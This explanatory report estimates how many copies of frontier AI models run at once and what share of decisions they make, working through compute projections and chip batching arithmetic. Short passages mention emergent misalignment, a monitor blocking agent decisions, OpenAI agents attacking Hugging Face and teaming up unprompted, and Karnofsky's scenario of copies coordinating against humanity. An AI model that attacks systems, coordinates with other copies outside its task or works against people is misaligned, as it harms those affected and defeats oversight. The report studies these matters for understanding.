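# How many copies of a frontier AI model run at once, and what share of decisions they make

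## What counts as a copy, an agent and a decision

A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A company trains such a model once, over weeks or months, to produce a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. The company can then load the same weights onto as many machines as it owns or rents, and each machine can serve many people. One model may be drafting a contract in Leeds, marking an essay in Manila and repairing a shop's website at the same moment. People who write about the scale of AI ask how many of these sessions run at once, how many decisions they involve and how similar those decisions are. The answers often get mixed up, partly because "copy", "agent" and "decision" each have several meanings.

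### Copies

A copy (engineers more often say "instance") is one running session of a trained model. Every copy uses the same weights, so all copies share the same knowledge, habits of phrasing and tendency to refuse certain requests. Copies differ in their context, which is the text a session works from. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the firm that set up the session), the user's messages, any documents and the results of earlier steps. Copies also differ in their tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's database. What a user tells one copy does not reach the others unless a person or program passes it on.

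In this report, a copy is a virtual instance, meaning the model as it takes part in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which part of an AI system could count as a mind, distinguishes the virtual instance from the model in the abstract and from the physical instance, which is a particular chip running the model. One chip can process many conversations in parallel, and successive messages in one conversation can go to a server in New York and then to one in Texas, so counting chips does not give the number of copies. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares such a conversation to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world although the shopper deals with a single cart.

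Some services switch a conversation between two models, a quick one and a slower one that reasons at length. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers links the thing we talk to with the thread of the conversation. For counting, though, it is simpler to treat a thread that switches models as a copy of one model and then a copy of the other.

Copies of a model share its weights, and whoever makes them decides what else they share. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on who should answer for harm that AI systems cause, points out that a copy can include the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. A school tutor and a coding tool may share only the weights. At the other extreme, an experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) involves a second deployment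 with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, running in an independent environment. Two such deployments would probably make far more similar choices than the tutor and the coding tool.

### The units of computing

Estimates of the number of copies start from computing power. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, the research institute Epoch AI assumes two FLOP for each parameter (weight) in use. It guesses that GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, which gives 100 to 600 billion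 FLOP per token.

Companies own chips of several generations, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's hardware for running models at around 480,000 H100-equivalents in about September 2025. OpenAI has not confirmed this figure.

Context length, the number of tokens a session holds, matters because the model consults earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one. The machine stores an index entry and its associated information for every token it has processed, and the model searches that store for each new token. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links to earlier tokens for the 101st token in Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is 8 attention heads (the parts that look back) times 80 layers times 100 earlier positions. By the same calculation, the 1,001st token would have 640,000. Long sessions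 therefore take up more memory, and fewer of them fit on a chip. Epoch AI notes that with long contexts, the speed at which the chip reads its memory typically limits writing speed, so dividing the FLOP available by the FLOP each copy needs will tend to give too many copies.

### Agents, and four counts of the same system

An agent is a copy, or a chain of copies, that uses tools to take actions over many steps instead of answering one message. There is no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such systems, draws on several existing definitions without choosing between them. It uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, which doesn't imply that a system has a will. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, also for Epoch AI, use the definition that is easiest to count, in which an agent is one continuously running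 session of a model like those behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A session can start other sessions, and the number of agents then depends on how an agent is defined. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Counting each session as an agent gives eighteen, which is the right number for measuring the load on the chips. If all eighteen pursue one goal, they are arguably a single agent. Arbel and colleagues prefer to group by goals, because a legal penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goal.

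Even with the definition fixed, "how many AIs" can mean four different things. Take an invented firm with 1,000 staff. In a given week 600 of them use the firm's AI service at least once. On Tuesday at three o'clock, 50 agent sessions are running, some on invoices and some on software. At that moment the model is writing text in 20 of them, while the other 30 wait for a database to reply or a test to finish. (The staff's chat messages would add a few more requests, which the example ignores.)

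| Count | What it counts | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Users per week | People who used the service at least once | 600 |
| Requests being processed now | Sessions in which the model is producing output at this moment | 20 |
| Agents running now | Open agent sessions, including those waiting for a tool | 50 |
| Human-equivalent workers | People whose work the output would match | 4 to 210, depending on the conversion |

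Strictly, only 20 copies are concurrent, because only 20 are producing output at the same moment. Published figures for "concurrent agents" are usually closer to the 50. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures a server only after the target number of agents have all been active for at least 30 seconds, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The test replays recorded coding sessions, which NVIDIA describes as alternating between reasoning and tool use. Anthropic also counts running agents, and had about 30,000 at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

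The last row of the table is the least stable, because its value depends on the method chosen. Li and Bye compare working hours. A session that never stops runs 168 hours a week against a full-time employee's 40, a factor of 4.2, so 50 nonstop sessions match the hours of 210 people (arithmetic). Epoch AI compares tokens. If the 20 active sessions each write 50 tokens a second through an eight-hour day, they produce 28.8 million tokens. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in the same day, so at that rate the firm has the equivalent of 120 extra workers. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals the work of between 4 and 36 people (arithmetic, with invented speeds and Epoch AI's conversion rates).

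All of these conversions also assume that work divides neatly among copies. The technologist Ramez Naam doubts this for hard problems (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*). In the experiments he reviews, more agents get through many problems faster, but the gain from adding agents shrinks very quickly on harder ones and may stop altogether. He acknowledges that the data are limited.

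### Decisions

A decision is a choice among open options that has some consequence outside the session. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to plan a poetry reading. It has to pick a place, draw up a guest list and deal with clashing dates, and the user may never have thought about any of these. They hold that the simplest description is that the AI decided, and that this implies nothing about consciousness. For measuring influence, it matters little whether sceptics are right that software only executes what people built it to do, because the agent's choices have the same effects either way.

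The size of the decisions being counted matters much more. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion "agent decisions" in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. If those decisions all came from the 30,000 agents, running day and night, that works out to roughly one every 80 seconds per agent, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same agents. Most of these decisions were presumably small actions such as opening a file, so a share that counted them alongside hiring decisions or medical diagnoses would be meaningless. Decision share therefore needs a stated domain, such as the votes in an election or the loans in a market. It is the fraction of decisions in that domain that a model makes or whose outcome its advice changes.

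If the invented firm needs new office chairs, a session might compare suppliers and place the order, in which case the model has made the decision. It might instead recommend a supplier for a purchasing clerk to approve, or only summarise the bids for the clerk to choose from. A recommendation that the clerk accepts adds to the model's influence only if the clerk would otherwise have chosen a different supplier. Influence through a summary is the hardest to detect, because it comes from what the model put first or left out, and the clerk will sincerely report having made the choice alone.

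In practice, the line between approving an agent's decisions and delegating them is blurred. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users of Claude Code let the tool's steps through automatically more often than new users do, though they also interrupt it. A person who approves every step in advance has handed over the decision, even if the log shows their approval. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, gives a rough idea of how much work people hand over. It found that 77% of business uses through Anthropic's programming interface (which lets a company's own software call the model) followed patterns of automation, against about 50% on the Claude.ai website. These are shares of uses, not of decisions, and a translation job can be fully automatic while containing hardly any decisions.

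Epoch AI has a finer scale for research work, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its own AI research at AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and none at AL5.

### Dispositions, and choices that are alike

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to choose one way rather than another in similar situations. A model can have dispositions without having a mind, although Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats "dispositions to act" as one of two things to examine when asking whether it has one. Users notice dispositions without needing a theory of them. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) starts from the observation that people feel able to recognise Claude by its behaviour, although they could not say what separates a model from a session.

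A model's dispositions have limits, since some prompts radically change its behaviour. They can also shift all at once. Beckmann and Butlin discuss "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives a model a broadly malicious character in unrelated settings. Because this training changes the weights, it affects every copy that runs on them.

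Correlation between copies (written ρ) measures how much knowing one copy's choice helps predict another's, beyond what the situation alone predicts. If one chair costs half as much as an equally good rival, every copy will pick it, but so would any sensible clerk, so that agreement comes from the prices. Even a small ρ can shift the total a lot. Suppose two chairs are equally good and clerks would split evenly between them. Each copy, in this invented example, has a 60% chance of picking one particular chair, and nobody knows in advance which. Two copies can still differ because a model draws each token at random from a set of weighted possibilities. They agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses, and ρ is 0.04. Yet among a million copies, about 600,000 pick the favoured chair, 100,000 more than in an even split.

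Copies of a model make correlated choices because they have the same weights, even if they run in different countries and never communicate. Coordinated choices are alike because the copies communicate. In July 2026 agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes hundreds of them forming teams and dividing up the work without being prompted to. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another. A monitor can read the messages that agents use to coordinate, and blocking those messages can stop the coordination, but it doesn't change the tendencies that copies share because of their weights.

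Some arguments about large populations of copies assume that the copies coordinate. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, arrives at a figure of "several hundred million copies" of a future human-level system and assumes, for the sake of argument, that they coordinate against humanity. A shared bias can affect an election or a market without coordination, as long as the copies' choices are correlated.

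A model's total influence depends on how many copies of it run, what share of decisions they make, and how similar their choices are. The number of copies limits how many decisions the model could handle, and its decision share is the fraction in a given domain that it actually handles or alters. A hundred million copies writing software have almost no direct effect on who wins an election, while a few thousand screening every mortgage application in a country would shape its housing market. Even at a high share, the errors of individual copies would mostly cancel if their choices did not lean in the same direction.

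## Projections that divide training compute by the cost of running the model

Most of the very large figures for the number of copies come from one piece of arithmetic. A company needs a great many chips, for several months, to train a large model. When the training ends the company still has the chips and can use them to run the model it has just made. Dividing the computing power of those chips by the power that one copy uses gives the number of copies they could run at once. Write C for the FLOP that go into training, T for the length of the training run in seconds, and r for the FLOP/s that one copy needs, and the sum is:

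copies = C ÷ (T × r)

Analysts have mostly applied this calculation to systems that do not exist yet, especially AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do at a computer. They therefore have to forecast the training compute (C) and guess how much compute each copy would need to run (r). The length of the training run (T) is the least uncertain input, because companies have tended to train their best models for around 100 days. The result is the number of copies the chips could run if they did nothing else, whether or not there is work for those copies to do.

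### Running costs borrowed from the brain

Karnofsky calculates his "several hundred million copies" in a footnote to his Cold Takes essay. He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with brains and other biological systems to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years, which he rounds to 300 million. That is enough to run 300 million copies for one year.

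The compute needed to run the model is the less certain of the two inputs. Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total drops to about 32 million copy-years (arithmetic). In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, given the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. For training compute, Karnofsky picked a figure that fits a system arriving around 2036. It is about ten times the compute available that year in Cotra's central estimate, and near the 30th percentile of the requirement estimated by one of her methods.

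He adds that a later arrival would only make his numbers larger. In his method, a system arrives later because it needs more training compute, so its developers own more chips when training ends and can run more copies if the compute needed per copy stays the same. That stops being true if the compute per copy rises along with the training compute, and the later estimates differ mainly over whether it does.

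A copy-year is one copy running for a year, so the number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long training took. If the training run lasted a full year, the chips could run 317 million copies at once. If it lasted 100 days, the company must have owned 3.65 times as much hardware to use the same compute, enough for about 1.2 billion copies at once (arithmetic). The difference doesn't affect Karnofsky's argument about AIs outnumbering people, since several hundred million copies are already enough for it. He also cautions that Cotra's framework is a bounding exercise, and that neither of them is literally predicting one system from one enormous training run.

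### Running costs borrowed from a real model

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, based his estimate of the compute needed to run a model on an existing one, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023. He assumed that training took 3×10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies that the chips delivered about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from Chinchilla scaling, the finding that a developer with a fixed training budget does best with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with P parameters takes 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², FLOP to train. Setting this equal to 3×10²⁵ FLOP gives 500 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, producing each token takes 10¹² FLOP, so the chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted 10 tokens a second as one copy, a generous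 allowance for everything a person might write, say and think, and arrived at 300,000 copies of GPT-4.

The estimated number of copies changes only slightly with the training compute figure. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. With that figure, the same steps give a slightly smaller model and about 250,000 copies (arithmetic).

By the same calculation, the number of copies grows with the square root of training compute, because training compute grows with the square of the parameter count and the compute needed to run the model grows in proportion to the parameter count. Davidson supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text. Training would then take 100 times as much compute and each token 10 times as much, so the training compute could run ten times as many copies, or 3 million.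 Assuming another increase of the same size, he projected 30 million copies for GPT-6.

### Running costs that stay flat

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, dropped the assumption that bigger models cost more per token. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series he published in June 2024, has the best-known figure of this kind, 100 million human equivalents by about 2027. He got there through prices:

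- He expected a leading company to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents in 2027 (the A100 is an older Nvidia chip), at about $1 per chip-hour.
- GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens.
- Thirty million chips would then produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
- A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour matches about 170 million people. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 200 million and sets half the chips aside for experiments.

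He gives two arguments for using a 2024 price for a 2027 model. First, GPT-4 cost less through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. Second, the square-root rule implies that a hundredfold rise in "effective compute" (physical computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) makes a model cost ten times more per token. But if better algorithms provide a tenfold gain within that rise and also make the model ten times cheaper to run, the two effects cancel. He concedes that savings in training often, but not always, carry over to running the model.

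An improvement that halves both the compute needed to train the model (C) and the compute needed to run each copy (r) brings the date of AGI forward but leaves the number of copies that can run on the training chips unchanged. Only improvements that cut running compute by a larger factor than training compute add copies to the first generation.

Aschenbrenner also trades copies for speed. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that a developer can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, so total output falls by four-fifths. Aschenbrenner uses this trade to go from copies at 5 times human speed to about a million copies at 100 times human speed. But a million copies at that speed still match 100 million people, so his figure omits the loss. At 5 times human speed, 100 million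 human equivalents are 20 million copies, which the trade turns into 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed (arithmetic).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not show a division of training compute by running cost. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeats a description from his October 2024 essay, in which a company can reuse its training resources to run "millions of instances" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on models already reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20, and on the effects of larger models and faster chips having roughly cancelled out so far. In the 2026 essay he also asks the reader to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and a tenfold speed advantage over everyone else. The 50 million could be human equivalents,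 which would take five million copies at ten times human speed, or it could be the number of copies, which at that speed would amount to 500 million human equivalents. He offers the figure as an illustration, so it is unclear which he meant.

The most detailed estimate of the computing power needed to run a model is in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean estimates that by the end of that year the leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second, on 6% of its computing power.

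Dean works with memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, instead of FLOP. He assumes a 2027 chip designed for running models, with 17.8 terabytes of memory, and a model of 10 trillion parameters that takes up 5 terabytes. Setting aside a little for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for stored sessions, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips and limiting it to ten sessions would instead give 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second on the same thousand chips. Multiplying copies by speed shows that the slow arrangement produces about 15 times as many tokens in total, so a count of copies means little without their speed.

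Dean's headline of a million copies at 500 words a second implies about 670 million tokens a second (arithmetic). His table for the last quarter of 2027 implies only 258 million, from an average of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The headline may describe the last weeks of the year, while the table gives the quarter's average. In his scenario, the typical model also shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming vastly more capable, as automated researchers find better algorithms. The last quarter's figures therefore depend on the scenario's explosion in AI research having already happened.

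### Ten thousand copies or two billion

This example shows the effect of the assumed compute needed to run the model by holding everything else fixed. It assumes a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which is towards the cautious end of the 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated chip production would allow by then. Spread over 100 days, the run needs chips delivering 2.3×10²² FLOP/s. Each copy is assumed to write 10 tokens a second, as in Davidson's projection. The totals below are calculated from these assumptions.

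| How the running cost is set | FLOP per token | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | 2.2×10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| Rises with the square root of training compute (Davidson's rule) | 8×10¹³ | 28 million |
| Fixed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, as for a brain | 10¹⁴ | 23 million |
| Scaled from the speed of GPT-4 on an H100 chip | limited by memory | 26 million |
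| Stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 10¹² | 2.3 billion |

The top row is the hardest to defend. GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train and uses about 3.5×10¹¹ FLOP per token, a ratio of 900 billion to one. If that ratio never changes, the chips that trained any model can run about 10,000 copies of it, regardless of the size of the training run. This would require parameters to grow as fast as training compute, with no growth in the amount of training text. The result also depends on which model is used to calculate the ratio. GPT-4 is believed to have 1.76 trillion parameters, and the same method gives about 69,000 copies if each token uses all of them, or 690,000 if each token uses a tenth, as some designs allow.

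The fourth row starts from the number of chips. Benjamin Todd estimated that one H100 can produce about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4. A model trained on 10,000 times as much compute would have about 100 times as many parameters, so each chip would produce 2.56 tokens a second. Epoch AI's central projection is that 100 million H100-equivalents will be available for training in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The 100 million chips would together produce 256 million tokens a second, enough for 26 million copies. Todd thought that memory limits the H100 to about 15% of its theoretical speed and that later chips might reach 50%, which would raise the total to about 85 million copies.

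Three rows give between 23 and 28 million copies, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The chip-based row uses the square-root rule to scale up from GPT-4, so it shares its main assumption with Davidson's row. The brain-based row matches them because the square-root rule happens to give about 8×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy for a training run of this size. For a run 100 times smaller, the rule would give a tenth of that. The bottom row assumes that the compute needed to run a copy stays constant through 2030, when it gives one copy for every three or four people alive.

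### One company's chips or the world's

The estimates so far count only one developer's chips, and usually only those from a single training run. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) argues that even these estimates are too high. If the company uses its training chips to run copies, it has none left to train the next model, which is the purpose of automating research. The article's split of a company's computing, which it calls extremely rough, is 60% for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. Copies that do research would have to take computing from experiments, which are already the scarce input to research. On this reasoning, a company should not run automated researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people.

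Dean accepts part of this. In his forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 35% of its computing for experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training and only 6% for running research agents, because more agents would leave too little for the experiments they propose. Aschenbrenner keeps half of his fleet for experiments and answers that automated researchers would waste less of that computing, because they would introduce fewer bugs and better judge which experiments to run. He thinks they could use the same chips at least ten times more effectively. How many copies a company runs for its own research depends on who is right about this, regardless of how many its chips could run.

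The opposite objection is that counting only one company's chips gives far too few copies. A company whose model can do any remote job as well as a skilled person could turn rented computing directly into revenue, outbid nearly every other user of the world's data centres, and spend the proceeds on renting more. Karnofsky similarly says that the first copies could earn the money to run billions. A rival with an equally good model would push up the rent, but the chips would still run AI workers whichever company won the bidding. A count based on the company's own chips is then right only for the first few months, unless the company or a government keeps the model off hardware it doesn't control. If someone steals or publishes the weights, the count is too low from the start.

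The argument for using the smaller pool of chips is that rivals will already have bought or booked the others, and that a government would want such a system kept on secure machines. This seems plausible for a short period but much less so for years.

Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, with each of the largest two or three companies using 15 to 20% of them. If the leader spends a fifth of its share on training, its training chips would be 3 to 4% of the world's total. Counting copies on all the world's chips instead of on that training cluster would therefore multiply the count by 25 to 33. This factor is large, but much smaller than the factor of 200,000 between the top and bottom rows of the table.

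The whole-world figure estimates how much AI labour there could be, but it overstates the number of copies of any one model unless one company wins the bidding for chips or one model's weights end up everywhere. If two companies with equally good models split the rented chips evenly, about half of the resulting AI workers run on each set of weights.

### What an hour of work costs

All of these calculations also assume that a copy producing tokens at a person's pace does a person's work. That assumption fails for models that reason at length before answering. A developer can now get a better answer by letting the model write thousands of tokens of reasoning, which raises the cost of each task but not the cost of training. If AI first reaches the level of top experts this way, the first expert-level copies will be expensive to run and there will be few of them.

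Extra reasoning lowers the projection in two ways. It lets a company reach a given level with a smaller training run, so the company owns fewer chips when it gets there, and it makes each task use more of them. Suppose that heavy reasoning lets a company reach human level with a hundredth of the training compute, but at 100 times as many tokens per task. By the square-root rule, the smaller run supports 2.8 million copies instead of the 28 million in the table. Dividing by 100 for the extra tokens leaves the equivalent of about 28,000 people. Both factors of 100 are invented for illustration.

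Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure by another route at the end of 2024, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing that year, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, a leading company would spend about $15 million an hour three years later. Greenblatt assumes that top human experts cost $300 an hour and that the first AIs to match them cost ten times as much, so this budget would pay for 5,000 copies running at once. He counts each copy as four people because it never stops working, which gives 20,000 human equivalents.

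Aschenbrenner's calculation uses almost exactly the same budget, since half of his 30 million chips at $1 an hour also comes to $15 million an hour. The gap between his 100 million human equivalents and Greenblatt's 20,000 therefore comes from the price of an hour's work, not from how much computing they expect. At 6,000 tokens an hour and $0.03 per thousand tokens, Aschenbrenner's human-equivalent researcher works out to 18 cents an hour, compared with $3,000 for Greenblatt's.

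Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 can be used to check both Aschenbrenner's and Greenblatt's estimates. Epoch AI puts an hour-long software task at 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which is 17 to 170 times Aschenbrenner's allowance. He assumed 100 tokens a minute for a person's work and said this already accounted for longer reasoning. Of his assumptions, this one has held up worst. At his price per token, an hour of human work would cost between $3 and $30, so $15 million an hour would pay for the equivalent of 2 to 20 million people, counting each nonstop copy as four (calculated from these figures). That range applies to software tasks GPT-5 can already do. Greenblatt was pricing work at the level of the best experts, where a model may need far more attempts, so his $3,000 could still be right for the hardest research.

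Davidson's assumptions have held up better, partly through luck, because two of his errors partly offset each other. His rule implied that GPT-5 would use 10¹³ FLOP per token, 17 to 100 times Epoch AI's guess of 100 to 600 billion for the actual model. (OpenAI may not have given the model the hundredfold increase in training compute that Davidson imagined.) But he also assumed 36,000 tokens for an hour of a person's work, and the hour-long software task took about 3 to 28 times as many. Multiplying Epoch AI's ranges for FLOP per token and tokens per hour gives 3×10¹² to 1.7×10¹⁴ FLOP/s for each human equivalent at work. Davidson's 10¹³ for a copy of GPT-4 falls inside that range, and Karnofsky's 2022 figure of 10¹⁴ falls near the top. The memory limit would further raise the number of chips needed.

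In a reply to a reader, Greenblatt estimated that the first copies would stay scarce for three months or less. He notes that GPT-4o mini, released about a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly 100 times cheaper and perhaps about as capable overall, an improvement of about 20 times a year. He acknowledges that he picked this example because it is striking, but he expects automated research to speed up the improvement. At 50 times a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million in twelve months. Even if the scarcity is brief, he thinks the order of events matters, because by the time expert-level copies are cheap, the same money will also buy a small number of copies well above expert level.

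Greenblatt also points out that a company might get more from cheaper settings that complete more tasks than from spending its whole budget on the best copies. One reader of his essay imagined a world with a few workers at ten times human cost and many weaker ones at a hundredth of human cost. The number of copies would then differ at each level of quality, and anyone citing a figure such as "100 million" would need to say which level it refers to.

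Dean expected the leading company to average 300,000 copies on research automation in the first quarter of 2027, at 230 tokens a second each. The nearest observation from 2026 is the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That count leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and includes agents that are waiting for a tool, so the tenfold gap is only rough. Dean's 300,000 are also not all copies of one model, because he averages over a range of smaller models and the successive versions of the largest one that he expects a company to run as training continues. Successive versions have different weights, and how alike they are depends on what the training in between changed.

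## How many copies the installed chips could run

Installed chips give a firmer starting point than projections of future systems, which depend on training runs that nobody has done yet, because engineers can measure how fast installed chips run a known model. As in Davidson's projection, the number of copies is the chips' total tokens per second divided by the speed of one copy. That total depends on how a machine shares its time among sessions and how much text each session has to read.

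### Why machines run copies in batches

An AI chip stores the model's weights in fast memory and does its arithmetic in separate units. To write a token, the machine has to move the weights from memory to those units, at a speed set by its memory bandwidth. A trillion-parameter model stored at half a byte per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, and a busy machine moves all of it again for every new token. The arithmetic for one session's token takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to move the weights, so a machine that served one person at a time would leave its arithmetic units idle almost constantly.

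Companies avoid this waste by batching. The machine groups many sessions, loads the weights from memory once, and uses them to write one token for every session in the batch.

The machine handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. It loads the weights from memory once for thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. It must load the weights again for each token, along with the session's stored record of earlier tokens, so it spends most of its time moving data.

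### One rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates both stages for two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the GB300. Nvidia joins 72 of these chips in a rack that works as one machine. By the end of 2025 it had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, or 3.4 million chips in all. Epoch AI assumed that every rack ran Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026.

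Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. But different sessions use different parts of the model, so once a batch has more than about 100 sessions, the rack has to load nearly all of the weights.

The standard request in the calculation has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. For a GB200 rack with B sessions in its batch, the times are as follows:

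- Reading the prompts takes 1 millisecond of arithmetic per session. Moving the data for this stage takes about a millisecond for the whole batch.
- Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 trips of the weights, or 868 milliseconds, however many sessions share them. Fetching the stored records adds 0.5 milliseconds per session.
- The arithmetic for writing adds another 0.5 milliseconds per session.

The rack can overlap these jobs. While it waits for the weights during writing, its arithmetic units can start reading the next batch's prompts, a technique that engineers call chunked prefill. The time for a batch is then the total arithmetic time or the total data-movement time, whichever is larger:

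time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The two are equal at about 870 sessions. In a smaller batch, the rack waits for data and has arithmetic to spare, so each added session raises the total output. In a larger one, the arithmetic units are already busy all the time, and an added session only slows the others down. Applying the formula to four batch sizes gives these results (arithmetic):

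| Sessions in the batch | Time for the batch | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 seconds | 667,000 | 133 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 seconds | 667,000 | 35 |

The rack needs at least 870 sessions, or copies, running at once to reach its full output. Each user would then get 770 tokens a second, far more than anyone can read. The rack could produce the same total for 19,000 sessions at 35 tokens a second each, and their stored records would take up about 5 of its 13.4 terabytes of memory.

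One input is uncertain because Epoch AI puts the arithmetic for writing at 0.3 milliseconds per session in one step and 0.5 in the final sum. With 0.3, the best batch would be about 1,090 sessions and total output would be about 15% higher (arithmetic).

With a prompt of 25,000 tokens, the best batch shrinks to about 130 sessions. Tripling the prompt length requires about ten times as much arithmetic for attending to earlier tokens, but loading the weights takes just as long as before. Far fewer sessions are therefore enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

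### From one rack to the world's Blackwell chips

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a fixed batch size. The speedup for a whole request is closer to 1.6 to 2 times, because reading the prompt gets no faster, and speculative decoding doesn't help once arithmetic is the bottleneck.

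In theory, a GB200 rack using these techniques can produce about 610,000 tokens a second, and all the racks together can produce 36 billion. Real machines are slower, so Epoch AI corrected for this using 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, from a public collection of speed tests kept by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. In the closest fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowers the estimate for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. The correction is partly guesswork for full racks, since the largest tests used much smaller systems.

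Epoch AI took 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users would accept, which is roughly what it observed for GPT-5.5 and a little below Claude Opus 4.7's 40 to 45. Dividing the world's output by 35 gives the number of copies. The output figures in the table are Epoch AI's, and the other three columns are arithmetic.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Copies at once | Copies per chip | All tokens read and written per second |
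|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 168 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 | 65 billion |

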